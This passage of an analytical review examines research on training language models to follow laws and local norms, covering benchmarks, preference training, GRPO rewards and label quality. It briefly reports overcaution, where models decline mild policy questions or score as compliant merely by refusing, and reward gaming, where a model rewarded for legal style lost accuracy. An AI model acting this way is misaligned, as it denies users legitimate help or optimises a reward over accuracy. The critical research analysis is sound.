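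The developers chose the expected responses, which no legal system prescribes. Yin and colleagues based them partly on a survey of 21 people from eight countries. Eleven wanted all three types of response that warn or refuse, and two wanted none of them. The refusals are the most debatable. For laws, the prompt specified requests that show "preferences or criticism on policies in a soft tone", so a student model would learn to decline requests that mildly criticize a statute. But a seller deciding whether to offer memberships in Germany or California has good reason to ask how their laws compare, and a lawyer would answer that question.

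Two annotators checked a sample of the requests, and those that both approved became the test set of 2,342 questions (the table's counts add up to 2,350). The remaining requests went into training, except any that involved a guideline from the test set. For each training request, a model wrote a good response and up to two kinds of bad response. The first kind cites the right guideline but applies it wrongly, for instance by giving help without a needed warning. The second kind handles the request correctly but cites a wrong guideline. In the paper's example, the correct guideline links a green hat with infidelity, and the altered one says that such a hat offends elders.

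This produced 26,382 pairs with wrong behaviour and 19,364 with a wrong rule, or 45,746 in all. The student was an already supervised fine-tuned version of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. It made one pass through the pairs, with β set to 0.01.

### The scores

GPT-4-turbo, the LLM judge, assigned each response to one of the four types and extracted the guidelines that the response mentioned. Response-type match is the share of responses of the expected type. Coverage is the share of the expected guidelines that a response mentions, and faithfulness is the share of the mentioned guidelines that were expected. If a question expects one guideline and the response lists five, including the right one, coverage is 1 and faithfulness is 0.2. Both measures apply only to SpecificAnswer and CompreAnswer questions. Factuality is the share of the mentioned guidelines that Command-R could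 confirm on the web.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Factuality | Response-type match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before preference training | 0.167 | 0.088 | 0.521 | 0.278 |
| Zephyr, all pairs | 0.521 | 0.149 | 0.628 | 0.473 |
| Zephyr, half of the pairs | 0.472 | 0.124 | 0.654 | 0.457 |
| Zephyr, wrong-behaviour pairs only | 0.469 | 0.164 | 0.564 | 0.516 |
| Zephyr, wrong-rule pairs only | 0.366 | 0.096 | 0.676 | 0.392 |
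| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 0.141 | 0.560 | 0.268 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.617 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4-turbo, retrieved guidelines | 0.407 | 0.168 | 0.653 | 0.288 |
| GPT-4-turbo, correct guidelines | 0.507 | 0.347 | 0.568 | 0.332 |

These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparisons between them are still useful because few other experiments separate a response's behaviour from the rule it cites.

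The trained Zephyr model beats all competitors "by a large margin" on response-type match and coverage, though the abstract claims this for every dimension. On faithfulness, it leads GPT-4o by only 0.008 and scores below GPT-4-turbo. On factuality, it leads GPT-4-turbo by 0.011 but falls behind when GPT-4-turbo's prompt includes retrieved guidelines.

A model that always helped would score between 0.25 and 0.31 on response type, depending on the weight of each type. All 11 untrained models scored between 0.268 and 0.295, so none showed much ability to judge when to warn or decline. The trained student clearly gained some of that ability, although it still chose the wrong type more than half the time.

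Annotators from nine countries compared responses from the trained student and GPT-4o, and the student's win rate was 18 to 20 percentage points higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness. These ratings are good evidence about tone and whether a warning is welcome, but weaker evidence about legal accuracy, since most people cannot tell from a confident sentence whether a statute contains the rule. Training hardly changed the general ability of the student, which scored 56.8% on the knowledge test MMLU before training and 56.6% after. On one general safety test, the share of harmless responses rose from 59.3% to 96.5%, so part of what the student learned was probably general caution.

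Yin and colleagues also compared results for Western and other countries. GPT-4o's coverage was 0.401 for Western countries and 0.310 for the rest, while the trained student's was 0.573 and 0.543. The student also had smaller gaps than GPT-4o in faithfulness and factuality, but a slightly larger one in response type. Yin and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the large share of non-Western material in the training data. However, a two-way split can hide differences between countries in the same group. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of child safety, scored how well models' responses suited different countries. Every model did best for Nigeria, while several had difficulty with Pakistan and India.

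In the regional comparison, the trained student's response-type match was 0.808 for Western countries and 0.789 for the others, both far above its overall 0.473. The comparison must therefore leave out many questions, probably those that name no single country. If so, the student usually gave the right type of response when it knew the place, but seldom did when it had to consider several places or decline to answer.

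### Better conduct without the exact rule

These results suggest that the student learned the form of a proper response more than the exact norm. The evidence comes from the comparison with GPT-4-turbo, since the student's faithfulness and response-type match both rose by about 70% from their starting points. With the correct guidelines in its prompt, GPT-4-turbo had more than twice the student's faithfulness but gave the expected type of response only a third of the time. The student gave the expected type more often but cited more rules that were not the expected ones. Yin and colleagues did not report testing the trained student with the correct guidelines in its prompt, which would have shown whether one model could have both advantages.

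Much of the student's gain in coverage seems to have come from listing more rules. In a published example, a user in Egypt wants to live-stream a traditional ceremony. GPT-4-turbo recommends equipment and raises no concern. The trained student mentions eight customs, two of which match the reference, so it scores 1 for coverage and 0.25 for faithfulness. The averages also suggest longer lists. If every question had one expected guideline, a response that found it would have listed about two guidelines before training and three or four afterwards. This is a rough estimate because some questions expect several.

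The ablations, in which Yin and colleagues left out part of the training data, support the same reading. The wrong-rule pairs should have taught precision, but a student trained on them alone scored 0.096 on faithfulness, barely above the untrained model. A student trained only on wrong-behaviour pairs scored 0.164, higher than one trained on the full set. Yin and colleagues write that the half-data version, which mixes both kinds, beats the two single-kind versions on every dimension, but in their table it leads only on coverage. The differences are small enough for chance to explain some of them. Still, the table gives no evidence that the wrong-rule pairs helped the student find the expected rule.

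Those pairs did improve factuality, which reached 0.676, the highest score in the table. This is probably because the bad responses contained distorted guidelines, so the student learned to prefer familiar claims to odd ones. Familiar claims are more often true, but they may have little to do with the question. The pairs also could not teach the student the test guidelines, because none of them appeared in training. Learning to prefer two weeks to 30 days for German parents would not help it answer a question about Egyptian ceremonies, so it had to rely on what Zephyr had already learned.

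Defenders of the method can fairly object that faithfulness is too strict, because a response loses marks for citing a true and relevant rule that the reference list lacks. This strictness helps explain why every model scored so low. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the measure, states that an unmatched claim is not necessarily false. Yin and colleagues added factuality to the evaluation for this reason, and the trained student improved on it. But Command-R could not confirm more than a third of the guidelines that the student cited. In the Egyptian example, it confirmed only two of the six unmatched customs. Even a list of true rules can fail a user who needs to know which one applies. The seller in Munich needs to know that the parents' refusal ended the matter, and seven other facts about German consumer law would obscure that.

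### Applying a rule the model already knows

If training on conduct draws on existing knowledge, a few examples might be enough to make a model apply a rule it already knows. In *Rule enforcement in LLMs*, Franch, Roberti and Blanzieri tested this on two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, which had to fill in forms by questioning the user. When a 16-year-old in Italy applied for a driving licence, the model that had not been trained on such examples thanked the applicant and asked for a date of birth.

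Franch and colleagues had a model write its own training data. It proposed ages, rephrased them, and answered direct questions such as whether a six-year-old can apply for a licence. These answers became the desired replies in the form-filling conversation. The 50 examples covered driving ages in Italy and the United States, along with implausible ages such as 140. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA and trained only on the desired replies, without pairing them with worse ones. They then ran each test ten times.

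| Test | Llama 2 before / after | Mistral before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence, applicant too young | 0% / 100% | 40% / 100% |
| Driving licence, places not in training | 0% / 100% | 30% / 100% |
| Marriage, applicant too young | 0% / 70% | 40% / 80% |
| Pension, applicant too young | 0% / 40% | 30% / 60% |
| Camp registration, no age problem | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The models' age checking generalized to other places and, less reliably, to other forms. Each test had only ten trials, so the difference between 70% and 80% is a single success and isn't meaningful, but a rise from 0% to 100% is unlikely to be due to chance. The camp form served as a control and showed that the models did not simply reject every young applicant, though it is only one form.

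In a sample conversation that Franch and colleagues present as an improvement, the trained model correctly tells a 23-year-old Italian that he is too young for a pension, but gives the minimum age as 60. The ordinary state pension age in Italy is 67, so the same error would mislead someone aged 62. The model's conduct has improved, but its knowledge of the law is still wrong. Training a model on its own answers can make it use what it knows, but cannot correct its factual errors, and Franch and colleagues warn that the method may reinforce existing biases.

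### Country-specific training in 2025 and 2026

Later studies confirm that training can change a model's behaviour considerably. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026) reports that preference training on culture-specific pairs cut a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's rate of culturally harmful responses from 72% to 3%. *We Politely Insist* (2025) used only 532 labelled examples to teach a Llama model *taarof*, the Persian etiquette of offering and declining. DPO raised the model's accuracy from 39% to 68% in situations where *taarof* was expected. Both studies concern customs, and neither shows whether a model can state a law correctly.

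In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) collected risky prompts for Indonesia, some adapted from English and some about local matters such as religion and ethnicity, and had GPT-4o write 2,014 safe answers. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers made Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model, significantly safer with little loss of its other abilities. This evidence is limited because the test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, and GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results. Some of the desired conduct is also political. For example, the model must not support separatism in any region, which is as much a choice about whose norms to follow as a matter of safety.

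Results in criminal law were less encouraging. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used Chinese and American court judgments to write 5,747 requests for help with offences. Responses were scored on whether they withheld help, warned or guided the user, and identified the right legal risk. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 withheld help in 83% of Chinese and 85% of American cases. However, it warned or guided users in only about 1% of cases, and identified the right risk in 0.1% of Chinese and 3.4% of American cases. Most of its safe responses were short refusals.

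Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 on widely used safety datasets. Supervised fine-tuning made the models significantly less safe in three of the four combinations of model and country. DPO did somewhat better but brought no consistent improvement. After training, Llama's responses included warnings more often but still identified the right legal risk in fewer than 10% of cases. As in SafeWorld, conduct improved more than knowledge of the rule. Because the training data were general, the experiment shows that ordinary safety data are a poor substitute for local legal examples, but not how well local examples would work. The models were weakest on common, non-violent offences such as illegal gambling, so it would be useful to include these in local training pairs.

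Refusal can also make compliance look better than it is. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, scored compliance and refusal separately for 20 models and found that some complied largely by refusing. Another test gave the models the full text of China's constitution and required them to apply its principles to a situation. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model complied with the content rules in 86% of responses but passed only 30% of the constitution cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 84% and passed 98%. A developer who counted only compliant responses would have preferred the DeepSeek model. The same problem affects preference pairs, because if the better response is always a refusal, the student model can learn to refuse without learning the rule behind the refusal.

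*Index SLM Technical Report* reports that the developers compared human-written refusals with refusals the student produced under a special instruction, and chose the student's as the better responses. One advantage is that both responses in a pair are then in the student's style, so they differ mainly in what they do. In SafeWorld, by contrast, a student could lower the loss partly by learning features of the generator's prose.

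Zhang and colleagues instead use two models. One writes down the norms that apply, and the other, which receives no training, answers the user with those norms in its prompt. They tested this on 483 of SafeWorld's questions about customs, with a new judge and a different definition of coverage, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2024. The second model alone had a faithfulness of 31.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on good responses raised it to 39.1%, and adding a trained norm-writing model raised it to 53.2%.

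Most of that last gain did not depend on training. An untrained norm-writing model brought faithfulness to 43.4%, and adding three examples to its prompt brought it to 49.3%. When two people scored a sample of 50 questions, the version with three examples did as well as the trained one. The norm-writing model was also about twice the size of the model that answered, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain. Still, stating the norm before responding seems to provide some of the precision that SafeWorld's pairs did not. Zhang and colleagues left statutory rules out of their training data, but the design suits law at least as well as custom, because the first step could fetch the statute instead of recalling it. A wrong norm would still mislead the second model, as they warn, but a lawyer could read the norm separately and correct it before the seller in Munich sends anything.

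## Training on model-written legal reasoning and verdicts

A student model can also state the norm itself if it learns to reason in writing before it answers. Developers usually teach this in two stages. First, a stronger teacher model writes out its reasoning on a set of cases, and the student learns to reproduce these texts through supervised fine-tuning. Then the student writes its own reasoning about cases, with no example text to copy. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and reinforcement learning makes attempts that end in the right verdict more likely.

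Many legal questions end in a short verdict, such as whether the seller in Munich may demand payment. This suits reinforcement learning, because a program can compare a verdict with a label with very little computation. Legal projects differ mainly in where they get the labels.

### One group of five answers

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) used this recipe to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to judge whether situations comply with two European Union laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. For the second stage, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024.

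GRPO has the student answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. Here the student wrote five answers to each case, and a short program gave each answer the reward

R = F × (C + 1/9)

where F is 1 if the answer follows the required format (reasoning between two markers, then a verdict in a box) and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. A correct answer in the right format therefore earns 10/9, or about 1.11, a wrong one in the right format earns 0.11, and an answer in the wrong format earns nothing. The advantage of answer i is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

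A_i = (R_i − mean of the five rewards) / standard deviation of the five rewards

Suppose the label is "permitted". Three answers reach that verdict in the right format, a fourth says "prohibited", and a fifth says "permitted" but omits the box. The rewards are 1.11, 1.11, 1.11, 0.11 and 0, with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.52. The advantages are 0.81 for each of the first three answers, −1.11 for the fourth and −1.33 for the fifth. The fifth scores lowest despite its correct verdict because the program cannot find it without the box.

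Training then adjusts the student's weights to raise, averaged over the tokens of each answer and over the five answers, the quantity

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

where r is a token's probability under the updated student divided by its probability before the update. The clip function holds r within a small distance ε of 1, which limits how much one lucky answer can change the student. D measures how far the student has moved from a frozen reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

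Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if one of the three correct answers cites an article that does not exist, training makes the invented citation more likely too. With only two possible verdicts, a student can also be right half the time by guessing. If all five answers earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the case.

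Some developers therefore reward the reasoning as well. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) adds a score from a model that checks the logic and the cited provisions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) instead uses law written in a formal language that software can check, so it can reward each intermediate conclusion separately.

Rewarding legal style alone can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to produce more citations, more legal jargon and longer answers. The model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because it stopped giving an answer in the required form. The reward kept rising with length beyond the model's 256-token output limit, so its responses were usually cut off before the final line with the answer. A higher limit might have restored some of the accuracy, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that test for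 later work.

### Cases written to a given verdict

Hu and colleagues generated their cases by first arranging each law as a tree of chapters, articles, paragraphs and points. For each path from the top of the tree to a single provision, they joined the text along the path into a seed. From each seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one case that the law permits and one that it prohibits. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

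The prompt included the case's intended verdict. It also included instructions to provide the parties, facts, legal issues, arguments and jurisdiction, without revealing the verdict or naming the law in the facts.

In the published example, the path ends at an exception to the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. The exception covers searches for suspects in certain serious crimes. In the generated case, German police look for a suspected human trafficker at Berlin's main station. A senior judicial authority has approved the operation for 48 hours, the police immediately delete everyone else's data, and independent observers watch throughout.

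The case is evidently meant to describe a permitted use, but its facts do not establish that. Article 5(2) of the Act also requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, registration of the system in an EU database. Article 5(5) lets each member state decide whether to allow such searches. The case covers none of this, probably because these paragraphs are on other branches of the tree. The generator also gave trafficking a minimum sentence of ten years under German law, when ten years is the maximum in section 232 of the Criminal Code. That mistake does not change the verdict, because the exception requires only a maximum sentence of at least four years.

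DeepSeek-V3.1 was also the teacher for the first stage. Its prompt contained the regulations, the verdict, and an instruction to investigate why the case was permitted or prohibited. The teacher was therefore justifying a verdict it had been given, and when that verdict was wrong, the student was trained on an argument for the wrong answer.

| Model | AI Act, % correct | GDPR, % correct |
|---|---|---|
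| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 55.70 | 66.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.26 | 64.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (generator and teacher) | 59.03 | 64.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.41 | 65.42 |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 63.66 | 75.69 |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement | 66.86 | 77.27 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 27 correct answers out of 842 on the AI Act and eight out of 506 on the GDPR, and the GDPR gain could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning raised the scores of a second student, Qwen2.5-7B, by 5 and 12 points, which is further evidence that the first stage works. But the scores they published for this model after reinforcement learning are identical to Qwen3-8B's in every chapter of both laws, almost certainly because of a copying error, so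 they can't be used to confirm the benefit of the second stage.

### Why the generator failed its own test

DeepSeek-V3.1 misjudged about 40% of the cases it had written, partly because it had the verdict when it wrote them but not when it took the test. If the cases were just difficult, larger models should have done clearly better. But DeepSeek-V3.1, which is more than 80 times the size of the Llama model, scored only three points higher on the AI Act and two points lower on the GDPR. This pattern is more typical of questions whose facts do not determine the answer, or whose labels are wrong.

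Many seeds may have been unsuitable for a verdict. The AI Act cases came from 842 seeds, and the tree of the Act built earlier for *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, also has 842 provisions and headings. If the seeds came from that tree, only 430 of them permit or forbid something. The Act also contains definitions, committee procedures and nine articles that amend other EU laws, and it is hard to see what a prohibited case under an amendment would be.

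A rough calculation shows why the accuracy of the labels matters. Suppose that DeepSeek-V3.1 judges 90% of the AI Act cases correctly, that a share q of the labels is right, and that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. It then agrees with the label in 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of cases. Setting this equal to the observed 0.59 gives a q of about 0.61. A perfect lawyer would score only 61% on such a test, so the student's 67% would have to come partly from something other than law. If every label is right, the generator and teacher misjudged 41% of the cases. The true share of correct labels is probably somewhere between 61% and 100%.

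The student may also have learned patterns in how the generator writes. The Berlin case lists one safeguard after another, including bias tests and observers that the exception does not mention. If permitted cases usually read like this, a student could learn to predict the verdict by counting reassurances. The untrained models would not have learned this pattern, which would explain why only the trained ones did well. Hu and colleagues report no test of this possibility, such as training a simple word-counting program on the same labels or changing the law in the prompt to see whether the verdict changes with it.

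In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues had the trained student write new AI Act cases from existing collections of unsafe prompts and responses. The untrained Qwen3-8B judged about 74% of these correctly, compared with 56% of DeepSeek's cases. The new cases may be more blatant, but an 18-point difference under the same law means that scores depend heavily on how the cases are made, and neither score measures knowledge of the AI Act by itself.

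The random split adds some uncertainty to the scores. Each seed produced two cases with opposite verdicts, and about half the seeds should have one case in training and the other in the test. The scores by chapter fit 125 test cases for one chapter of the AI Act and 67 for another. Both numbers are odd, so at least some pairs were split. This could lower the scores, because a student that merely remembered the verdict for a provision would get the test case wrong. It could also raise them, because the pair shows which facts the generator treats as decisive. Splitting by provision, as Bashir and colleagues did with the German Civil Code, would have removed this uncertainty.

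Hu and colleagues had three PhD students in computational linguistics and law rate a sample of 50 cases per law, from 1 to 5, on agreement with the legal norms, coherence and relevance to AI safety. Scores for agreement with the norms averaged about 96% of the maximum for each law, though on the AI Act one student gave 88% and the other two 99%. The ratings are good evidence that the cases are readable and on topic. They are weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because nothing indicates that the reviewers decided the cases without knowing the intended verdict. Even a blind review of this size would leave a wide margin of error. If the reviewers had agreed with 45 of 50 labels, the true share of correct labels could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

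The prompt's request for a plaintiff and a defendant also suits the AI Act poorly. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the Act, and many of its duties, such as keeping technical documentation, have no natural plaintiff. The request suits the GDPR better, since that law lets people go to court themselves as well as complain to an authority. The choice between "permitted" and "prohibited" is too narrow for both laws, because a lawyer would often answer that a provision does not apply.

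### Verdicts from enforcement cases and a questionnaire

*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project from the same group, did include "not applicable" as a verdict. It used 6,348 cases under the AI Act, the GDPR and HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning, and a verifier checked each text for relevance and legal compliance before it went into the training data. This is safer than asking the teacher to argue for a known verdict, because the verifier can reject faulty reasoning. However, 5,080 texts passed, about as many as there were training cases, even though the teacher got roughly one test case in seven wrong. The teacher presumably had several attempts at the hard training cases, and some of the accepted reasoning may have reached the right verdict by luck.

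The student, OpenThinker-7B, averaged 79.7% over the three laws before this training, 87.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 88.3% after reinforcement learning. Its teacher scored 86.5%. Reinforcement learning again added little, about four more correct answers in the whole test. But without any supervised fine-tuning on legal reasoning, it raised another model's score on the AI Act, that of Qwen2.5-7B, by 20 points. Models therefore seem to learn much the same thing from both stages.

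*Context Reasoner* describes its cases as real, but they come from a collection by Li and colleagues, who report that some are synthetic. The AI Act was too new to have any cases, so they worked through the possible answers to an online compliance questionnaire and had GPT-4o write a story for each combination. They used the questionnaire's result as the label. This is a better source of labels than the generator's own judgement, because the same answers always lead to the same result. But a label can still be wrong if the questionnaire is wrong or the story departs from the answers.

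For the GDPR, the prohibited cases are real enforcement cases, while the permitted ones are mainly technology companies' privacy policies, which Li and colleagues presume to be lawful. The two kinds of document look quite different, so a student could score well by telling a penalty decision from a privacy policy. A student that always answered "prohibited" would be right about 78% of the time.

There is direct evidence that training on these verdicts does not transfer well. In *Safety Compliance*, an 8-billion-parameter version of the earlier model scored 57.2% on the AI Act and 62.9% on the GDPR in the new test. Qwen3-8B without this training scored 56.4% and 65.4%. Training on thousands of cases under the same two laws apparently brought no benefit on cases from a different generator. Wrong labels in the new test may partly explain this, but a model that had learned to apply the GDPR should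 have gained at least a little.

### Reasoning built from court documents

*LegalOne* takes more of its answers from courts and statutes. Its developers trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights for Chinese law, starting from the Qwen3 base models. They began with mid-training, which continues the original next-token training on selected text. They used about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them from legal text. Of the legal documents, they kept only those from the past five years, and they gave priority to provisions still in force.

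The synthetic part of this text included paraphrases as well as the reasoning examples built from commentaries and textbooks. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights rewrote source texts in different styles, so that the student model would be trained on the same rule in several wordings. Software then compared the meaning of each paraphrase with its source and removed poor matches. This filter catches paraphrases that stray from the subject, but would probably miss one that changed "two weeks" to "30 days".

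To limit forgetting, the developers sorted the text by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. They started with familiar text and brought in the rest as the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, rose to its maximum. If a is the current learning rate divided by the maximum, the share of the most familiar text is

0.2e^(5(1 − a)) / (0.2e^(5(1 − a)) + 0.8)

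This is 97% at the start, 75% when the learning rate is halfway up, and 20% at the maximum.

The supervised fine-tuning data came from a process called LEAD, which tries to combine model-written reasoning with real judgments. *LegalOne* argues that even the best general models make legal mistakes, which a student model would copy from their reasoning, and that real judgments are reliable but omit many of the reasoning steps. Software divides recent Chinese judgments into facts, reasoning and decision, and links the statutes they cite to a legal database. The parts become tasks, such as working out the reasoning from the facts or predicting the decision. A model also writes questions that a party, lawyer or judge might ask about the case, and the developers add real questions from legal advice websites.

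A general model works through these tasks in steps. To predict a judgment, it has to establish the facts, identify the disputed issues, retrieve the rules, apply them and reach a conclusion. At each step it can search for statutes and earlier cases, and it has instructions from legal practitioners about procedure and common pitfalls. A model then merges the steps into one continuous argument, and an LLM judge scores the result. LEAD discards any example that scores below 7 out of 10 on any criterion. The final set has 500,000 examples, including general-purpose ones.

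Before the merging, another rewrite removes references to the retrieved material, so that the reasoning appears to come from the model's own knowledge. The rationale is that users will not supply the statutes, and a student model trained to expect them might invent them. But the student also learns to write as confidently as a model that has just looked up the law, even when it does not know the provision. Another weakness is that the judge's criteria cover logic, consistency, brevity and language, but not whether the conclusion agrees with the court's decision.

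The court's decision does count in the reinforcement stage, which has five steps.

| Task | What supplies the correct answer | How the reward works |
|---|---|---|
| Recite a provision | The statute | Overlap in wording |
| List the provisions that apply to some facts | A reference list | Share of matches, counting both omissions and extras |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | A question built from a legal document, with 16 options | Right or wrong |
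| Predict a judgment | The court's decision | An LLM judge compares the two |
| Draft a legal document | Marking criteria from a specially trained model | Score on the criteria |

Guessing rarely works with sixteen options, unlike with the two verdicts in *Safety Compliance*. Overlap in wording is a weaker check, since a provision with one wrong number still overlaps almost completely with the correct text. In the second task, a provision counts as found if the overlap score exceeds one half, so an outdated version of an article could pass. For predicted sentences and fines, the reward allows a margin of 10%. If the court imposed 36 months in prison, a prediction of 39 months earns the full reward and 40 earns none. A margin makes sense because judges have discretion, but the cut-off is arbitrary.

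The developers also changed how the algorithm, a relative of GRPO, computes the average reward against which it compares answers. They weighted each answer's reward by the answer's length. If a correct answer of 100 tokens has a reward of 1 and a wrong answer of 900 tokens has a reward of 0, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the weighted average is 0.1. The wrong answer is then only slightly below the average, so training discourages long answers less when one of them is wrong. *LegalOne* offers a proof that this weighting introduces no bias, but the proof treats the average as independent of the answer being scored, although the average includes that answer's length and reward.

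### What LegalOne's results can separate

Two tests measure the effect of the stages. JEC-QA consists of questions from China's national legal examination, and LexEval covers a wider range of legal tasks.

| Training | JEC-QA: 1.7 / 4 / 8 billion weights | LexEval: 1.7 / 4 / 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own general version | 28.1 / 39.6 / 44.6 | 49.5 / 56.7 / 60.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.3 / 46.0 / 52.6 | 44.8 / 59.7 / 63.7 |
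| Mid-training, then fine-tuning | 39.8 / 53.8 / 56.4 | 57.1 / 66.1 / 68.3 |
| All three stages | 41.2 / 55.7 / 62.4 | 60.6 / 67.6 / 71.2 |

The smallest model did worse than Qwen's own version when trained only on the reasoning examples, but improved by more than 12 points on both tests when mid-training came first. It probably needed more legal knowledge before it could learn legal reasoning. On the examination, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's score by six points and the others' by less than two. The benefit was much clearer than in the European studies. One reason may be that the rewards covered several kinds of task and that more of the answers came from outside the generator.

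However, the comparison does not show how much the elaborate LEAD workflow adds, because no version was trained on the same cases with reasoning that a general model wrote in the ordinary way. The developers also included all the fine-tuning examples in the last part of mid-training, so some of the gain shown for mid-training in the table may come from seeing the LEAD examples more often.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had written much of its mid-training data, scoring 62.4 to 62.1 on the examination and 71.2 to 69.5 on LexEval. It also beat GPT-5 by three points on the examination. These models date from 2025, but the result shows that a model can outperform its generator when statutes and courts supply part of the answers.

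The same large Qwen3 model graded LexEval's writing tasks and gave its own texts the highest average mark. Its marks may also have been biased towards a student model trained on its text. The examination does not have this problem. However, reinforcement learning on legal data alone raised the largest model's score on a mathematics test from 65.6 to 73.2, so some of the gain on legal questions may come from better general reasoning.

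### Simulated clients and model-written marking schemes

In practice, lawyers rarely receive all the facts at the start. Whether the German membership contract is valid may depend on whether the child paid at once out of pocket money, which a parent may not think to mention. *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynthLaw, a training dataset of 4,532 simulated consultations in which a lawyer questions a client and then drafts a complaint to the court. Each consultation is based on a Chinese civil judgment.

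GPT-4o played the client, the lawyer and a supervisor. The client knew the facts and the claim from the judgment, and had a personality that might make them vague or forgetful. The lawyer knew the court's analysis and the statutes it applied, and had a list of points to cover. The supervisor checked each reply and asked for corrections. The judgment supplied the correct answer, but this setup is artificial because a lawyer drafting a complaint does not know how the court will rule. A student model that copies this lawyer may sound more certain than the facts allow at that stage.

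Supervised fine-tuning on these consultations and 4,000 ordinary ones, with no reinforcement learning stage, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score for the legal complaints it wrote from 57.8 to 73.7, just above GPT-4o's 71.4. The largest gain, from 41.5 to 91.7, was for following the template. The score for facts and reasons rose from 37.8 to 54.2, while the score for correct legal language rose by only three points. GPT-4o did most of the grading and also played the client in the test. When a Qwen model played the client and supervisor instead, the fine-tuned model's gain in conversational skill fell from 7.6 points to 4.0. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o being the better client, but the fine-tuned model may also have adapted to the client used in training.

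Open questions with no court judgment to check answers against need another substitute for the correct answer. *Autodata* uses a marking scheme in its legal experiment. The model Kimi-K2.6 reads a court opinion or other legal document and writes a question with about 17 weighted criteria. During training, the student model answers each question eight times, Kimi-K2.6 marks the answers against the criteria, and GRPO uses the marks to make the student more likely to produce the better answers.

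The first questions were too hard for the student, Qwen3.5-4B, which averaged 16% of the marks. On many questions, at least four of its five trial answers scored zero, so the scores differed too little to be of much use for GRPO. The developers therefore added a loop in which a judge examined the trial answers and sent unsuitable questions back with suggestions. After about five rounds per question, the student averaged 28%, and its scores on the same question varied much more.

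They trained one copy of the student on 2,800 of the original questions and another on the same number of revised ones. On PRBench-Legal, a test of 500 legal questions, the student got 28.0% of the marks before training, 37.7% after training on the original questions and 44.1% after training on the revised ones. An untrained model about 100 times as large got 40.4%. GPT-5 marked the answers, and the order was the same when Kimi-K2.6 marked them. These are strong results because the test did not come from the generator that wrote the training questions. *Safety Compliance*, by contrast, reports scores for its trained student only on cases from DeepSeek-V3.1, which also wrote the training cases.

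The marking schemes are still not based on a binding text. If Kimi-K2.6 misreads an opinion, the mistake enters the criteria, and the student model earns marks for repeating it. The method also rewards good legal analysis in general more than knowledge of a particular jurisdiction's law. To teach German law this way, a developer would need German sources and someone to check the criteria against the German code.

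## How the generator's errors and assumptions reach the student

A developer who asks a generator for examples of German law leaves many decisions to it, such as which rules to ask about and what to write when the supplied text doesn't cover a point. The reviewer model then determines which mistakes stay in the data, and an LLM judge may determine which of the student's answers count as good. An error can enter at any of these points. Whether it shrinks or grows depends on how the developer trains the student and how the student selects its answers.

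### Topics the generator leaves out

If the generator writes no question about a rule, the student gets no practice in applying it. SafeWorld started from 100 guidelines per country, however large the country's body of law. Yin and colleagues state that all of these came from what GPT-4-turbo had already learned, and the later check for "well-known" guidelines again favoured familiar ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how generative models over-represent the most common patterns in their training text, so synthetic data tend to lose the rare material. A rare legal rule can matter a great deal to the few people it affects, as the rule on an heir's possession does.

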